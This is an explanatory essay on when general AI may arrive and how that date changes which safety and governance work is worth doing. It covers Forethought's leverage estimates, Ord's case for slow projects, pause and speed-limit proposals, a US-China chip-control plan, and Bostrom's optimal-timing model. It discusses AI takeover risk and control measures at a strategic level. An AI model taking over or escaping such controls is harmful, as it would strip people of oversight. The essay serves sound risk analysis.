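Discounting makes sense for money. A dollar invested in 2035 at 3 percent a year above inflation grows to $3.78 by 2080, so a government can cover a bill due in 2080 by setting aside about a quarter of it in 2035. Discounting makes less sense for lives, because a life saved in 2035 doesn't grow into four saved by 2080. Discounting lives at 3 percent a year would also make one death today worse than two million deaths 500 years from now, which few people would accept.

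At a discount rate of zero, the date hardly affects how bad the harm is. If humans would otherwise have stayed in charge of Earth for another 10,000 years, losing control in 2080 instead of 2035 gives them 45 more years, less than half a percent of that time.

Someone who cares only about people alive today can reach the opposite conclusion without discounting later harms. About half of those people are over 31 and would be over 85 in 2080. Most of that half would still be alive in 2035 but dead by 2080. Jones's result holds even if future generations are given no value, but his 5 percent figure is for a danger within the next two decades. A danger in 2080 would threaten far fewer of the people he counts.

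### What people now call a long timeline

Few people who follow AI closely still expect to wait until 2080. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, in April 2025 that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing, while people with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come within about 30 years and thought preparing would be a waste of time. She mentions an essay from 2016 that spent 8,500 words defending a chance of just over 10 percent that such AI would arrive by 2036. By 2025, many of the people known for long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the same range that people with short timelines had once given as a reason to start preparing.

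Toner thinks the old debate was sensible because the two sides disagreed about a fact that affected what to do. Many of today's sceptics still describe their timelines as long, but they expect general AI sooner than the old long-timelines side did. Assuming the same spread as before, the LEAP experts' median of 2050 implies about a 32 percent chance of general AI by 2041.

Some of Toner's readers thought she had listened too much to the technology industry. One described a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes. Another, commenting on Toner's site, cited a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI.

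Doubts about current approaches don't imply a late date, because researchers may find new approaches. Some forecasts are still very late, such as the surveyed researchers' date of 2098 for the full automation of labour. With the same spread, even that date would give about a 6 percent chance of arrival by 2041.

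## How the expected date changes which work is worth doing

Someone who wants to do something about general AI has to choose what to do, because money that pays for an emergency plan next year can't also train students who will be most useful in the 2040s. The choice depends partly on when AI is likely to arrive and partly on how much each option would achieve if AI arrived then.

### Probability times leverage

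The weight a date deserves in planning is its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if general AI arrived then. Suppose a charity thinks general AI is twice as likely to arrive around 2035 as around 2028, but its staff could do three times as much good in the 2028 case because few other people would be ready. Then 2028 deserves one and a half times the weight of 2035, and the charity should prepare mostly for 2028 even though it is less likely.

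People who want to concentrate on very early dates usually argue that fewer people are preparing for them and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but adds that a later date gives people time to build up money, staff and understanding. It also separates two ways of doing good:

value of preventing a takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without one

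value of improving the future = increase in its value × chance that no takeover happens

Work to improve the future, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize a country, achieves little if AI takes over anyway. It therefore achieves more if general AI arrives when a takeover is less likely. Preventing a takeover achieves more if general AI arrives when the future would otherwise go well.

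### Why 2035 might be a better date than 2027 or 2045

Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happens by 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably do it, in a world much like the present one, with no binding international agreement. By 2035, other companies or China might be ahead, and governments would have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation would probably be slower.

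The note's two writers each estimated the chance of a very good future at each date, assuming no AI takeover. One of them gave these figures.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with influence have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
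| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The first row shows why the middle date comes out best. In the 2027 case, this author gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead, and a 22 percent chance of a coup or something similar if it does. China has a 10 percent chance of such a lead, and a 50 percent chance of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. The total risk is about 24 percent, with 19 points from a US lead and 5 from a Chinese lead. In the 2045 case, the US part falls to about 2 points because slower progress gives others time to react, but the Chinese part rises to 25.

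The future is worth about 30 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by this author's figures, and about 50 percent more by the other author's. Leaving aside how likely each case is, the higher estimate means that cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Someone who also thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should aim at 2027 only if the same effort would cut the risk there by more than 3 points for each point it would cut in the 2035 case.

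The two authors agree much more closely on the ratio than on the figures behind it. For 2027, one puts the chance of a very good future at 21 percent and the other at 4.4 percent, mainly because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. This disagreement hardly affects the ratio, because each author is consistently optimistic or pessimistic across the three dates.

Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its authors describe some of their numbers as "illegible guesses". They had expected later dates to look better, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. The note gives 14 percent for the last column of the table, though the four figures multiply to 16 percent. The ranking also depends heavily on the view that a Chinese lead would be much more dangerous than an American one. To anyone who doubts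 that, 2045 should look better than it does in the table.

### Why staff and funders might aim at different dates

Forethought suggests that people who already know the subject well and can start at once should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives early. If AI research is automated by 2027, the field will be short of such people rather than money, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in so little time. Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, when there will have been time to found organisations and train researchers. They might also be able to pay for any number of AI systems that do research as well as humans before superintelligence arrives. People who want to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover should tentatively focus on 2045.

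Waiting also lets resources grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in eight years. But governments and other donors would also spend more by then, so each extra dollar would probably do less. It would be foolish to assume this growth will continue until 2080, since even 10 percent a year would multiply the community's resources about 170 times by then. Movements also lose members, money and interest.

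The advice on preparing for general AI to arrive in 2027 has changed since January. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, so this early case now seems more likely. But most new projects would now achieve less in that case, because so little time is left. A team that starts hiring now might get only a few months' work done before the end of 2027.

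### Planning for a broad range of dates

Toby Ord, whose forecast runs from 2029 to 2126, thinks people should plan for the whole range instead of picking a date. In his essay for Forethought, he recommends preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least ready then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may do too much and neglect work that needs five years or more.

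Ord's examples of slow work include founding a research field, writing a book, completing a PhD, training students and rising through a large organisation. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told him he was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

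The risk that transformative AI will arrive too soon is a fairly small reason for Ord not to write another book, though he used to think it was too late. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. For slower projects, the same calculation gives very different answers under early and late forecasts. The table uses lognormal timelines with medians of 2035 and 2080 and a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that a project is worthless if AI arrives before the project has its effect.

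| Time until the project pays off | Value kept, median of 2035 | Value kept, median of 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 100% |
| 5 years | 72% | 99% |
| 10 years | 46% | 95% |
| 20 years | 21% | 84% |
| 40 years | 7% | 62% |

On the 2035 forecast, a 20-year project has to be nearly five times as good as a one-year project to be worth choosing, and a 40-year project has to be more than 14 times as good. On the 2080 forecast, they have to be only 1.2 and 1.6 times as good. Five-year projects are reasonable on either forecast, which supports Ord's complaint that specialists undervalue them. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI.

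If general AI arrives later, the world will also be less familiar by then. Large language models didn't exist nine years before Ord wrote. By 2035 there could be new leading companies, a different kind of AI, mass unemployment or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. He therefore advises people to rely less on plans that suit today's companies and politicians, spend less time on daily AI news, and avoid statements that would discredit them if general AI came late.

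### The dispute over slow work

One reply to Ord is that most people, or at least those doing most of the skilled work, should still concentrate on early dates. Early arrival is more dangerous, and easier to prepare for because less will have changed. People also think more realistically about a near future than a distant one. The reply's forecast is a 25 percent chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. That forecast looked bold in the spring of 2026 but is now fairly ordinary.

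Some work is useful even if the expected date turns out to be wrong. A team that learns to monitor today's models will probably still be useful if general AI arrives in 2045, but a plan to train schoolchildren won't help if it arrives in 2028. Preparation for early dates deserves extra weight when it would also help if AI arrived late, and preparation for late dates wouldn't help if it arrived early. But people who spend ten years on urgent short-term tasks may never found the research field that would have helped in the eleventh, and Forethought points out that putting off slow work often has a downside.

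The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for projects that take decades. He thinks general AI still needs important new ideas about intelligence. In his view, these come from a small number of original thinkers and often have to come one after another, so adding researchers speeds progress very little. He also thinks that if general AI arrived within five years, everyone would die, because nobody would have learned to align it by then. He says people who can't help in that case should stop worrying about it and work on something that would help in 20 or 50 years.

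He adds an argument about funding that doesn't depend on his view of the date. Suppose 100 funders agree that general AI has a 70 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and each separately funds the best project it can find. All 100 may choose quick projects, although there is a 30 percent chance that AI arrives later. The hundredth quick project may then do much less good than the first slow one would have. Researchers who know how funders choose will stop proposing slow projects, and funders will conclude that no good ones exist. A funder can avoid this by asking what others already fund.

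Benson-Tilsen's claim about missing ideas has become harder to defend since AI began solving famous mathematical problems. Anyone who thinks careful work could prevent disaster in the next five years should reject his reason for ignoring that period. The funding argument holds even if general AI is expected in 2035, as long as funders do neglect slow work.

### Work for 2035, for 2080 and for both

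The table applies these considerations to some concrete choices, assuming that the work starts in 2027.

| Work | If general AI arrives in 2035 | If it arrives in 2080 | Pays off by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans that use current safety methods | Ready within a year or two | Long out of date | 2035 |
| Laws that require outside testing of AI | Several years of enforcement | Useful if legislators keep them current | Both |
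| Training graduate students in AI safety | A few years of work from each | Whole careers, and students of their own | Both |
| Teaching schoolchildren about AI risk | A 15-year-old is 23 | The same person is 68, after a full career | Mostly 2080 |
| Basic research into AI that people can prove safe | Probably unfinished | Decades to succeed | Mostly 2080 |
| An international inspection body | Useful if countries agree quickly | Useful if the agreement lasts | Both |
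| Raising human intelligence through genetics | Any children are still small | They are in their forties | 2080 |

Emergency plans depend most on an early date, but they cost little, so a government can justify them even if it thinks 2080 is more likely, as long as somebody rewrites them every few years. Genetic work depends most on a late date, because the people it produces would have to grow up before they could help. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with superintelligence.

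Forethought thinks supporting candidates for state or junior national offices is more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because some of them will have reached powerful positions by then. If AI arrives in 2027, only the people who already hold those positions matter.

Work that pays off whether general AI arrives early or late isn't always the best choice. Donors who are unsure of the date may prefer a testing law because it would help in either case, which could leave basic research short of money. A large funder can support several kinds of work, whereas a person usually has to pick one career. It makes sense for some people to write emergency plans and others to start 30-year research programmes, even if they all agree on how likely each date is.

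### Moving the date

People can also try to change when AI arrives. A pause could raise the value of slow projects that now look too late, because they would have more time to produce results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) adds that if a pause succeeded, people couldn't leave the world's other problems to superintelligence. Climate change and peace between the great powers would then deserve more effort than they get in plans that assume AI will soon solve everything.

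In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option of buying time and didn't ask for an immediate pause. Dario Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

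In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI research. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies aren't on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that China could probably steal the method for training such an AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He also estimates how much delay various milder measures would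 bring.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| A waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A six-week delay to a single large training run would push dangerous abilities back by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are median estimates from a model that had badly underestimated AI's effect on research a few months earlier, so they could easily be wrong. But even if the true delays are several times longer, such measures would postpone general AI by months, and only something much larger could postpone it from 2035 to 2080.

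AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends, rather than predicts, a larger measure in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how this would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at about the level of the best human minds and use these AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

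The plan aims for about 2040 rather than 2080 because a long delay becomes dangerous. Alexander points out that arms agreements tend to collapse, and that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips might reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary university equipment, which no inspector could find. A longer wait also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped prevent.

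*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence for as long as it takes people to learn to build it safely. It acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead in AI and that inspections might leak sensitive information. Both plans need trust and political will that governments haven't shown. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reports that in September President Trump dismissed the need for added controls, saying that AI needs only a strong and smart president. A long delay is therefore unlikely, but if it would greatly reduce the risk of disaster, the leverage rule can still justify working for it.

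### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Delay also harms people who will die before superintelligence arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what date would be best if only people alive today counted. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching it now and never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people longer lives on average when

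(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. But people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best wait in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

where *p* is the risk if people launch today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best time to launch is now.

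| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk of 10% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No wait | No wait | 20 years |
| 10% | No wait | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when progress is fast, and often not worthwhile when it is slow, because people die faster than the launch gets safer. In this version of the model, if the starting risk is 95 percent or lower, the best wait is never longer than about 32 years at any rate of progress, so delaying a launch from 2035 to 2080 is never the best choice.

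That result depends on how much people value distant years. If they discount each later year of life by 3 percent, the centuries after a successful launch count for much less. With a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, this discount lengthens the best wait from 31 years to about 90. A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would also reduce the harm of waiting.

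Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until general AI exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's call to stop now. Bostrom worries that people would find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one, or that research would move to secret military projects. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly when it ended. The AI Futures Project would answer that a company with a finished system and rivals a few months behind may have no time to pause. Bostrom concedes that current leads over rivals are short, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

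The main objection is that counting only existing people nearly determines the answer. If future generations count too, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh a long delay. Suppose 800 billion people could live after the present generation. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save 8 billion future lives on average, about as many as there are people alive today. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. He leaves future generations out of the new paper to study one moral view at a time.

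Critics also say the model misrepresents people alive now. Many people care whether their grandchildren will live and whether humanity will continue, and some would refuse a large risk of killing everyone even if taking it lengthened their own expected lives. Bostrom replies that people also want their parents and grandparents to live, which is a reason to hurry, and that governments already care much more about current citizens than about distant generations. That is true, but caring less about future people is very different from giving them no weight.

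The model also gives no value to human control. The risk it includes is that AI kills everyone, so a future in which people lived for 1,400 years under a superintelligence they could never overrule would count as a success.
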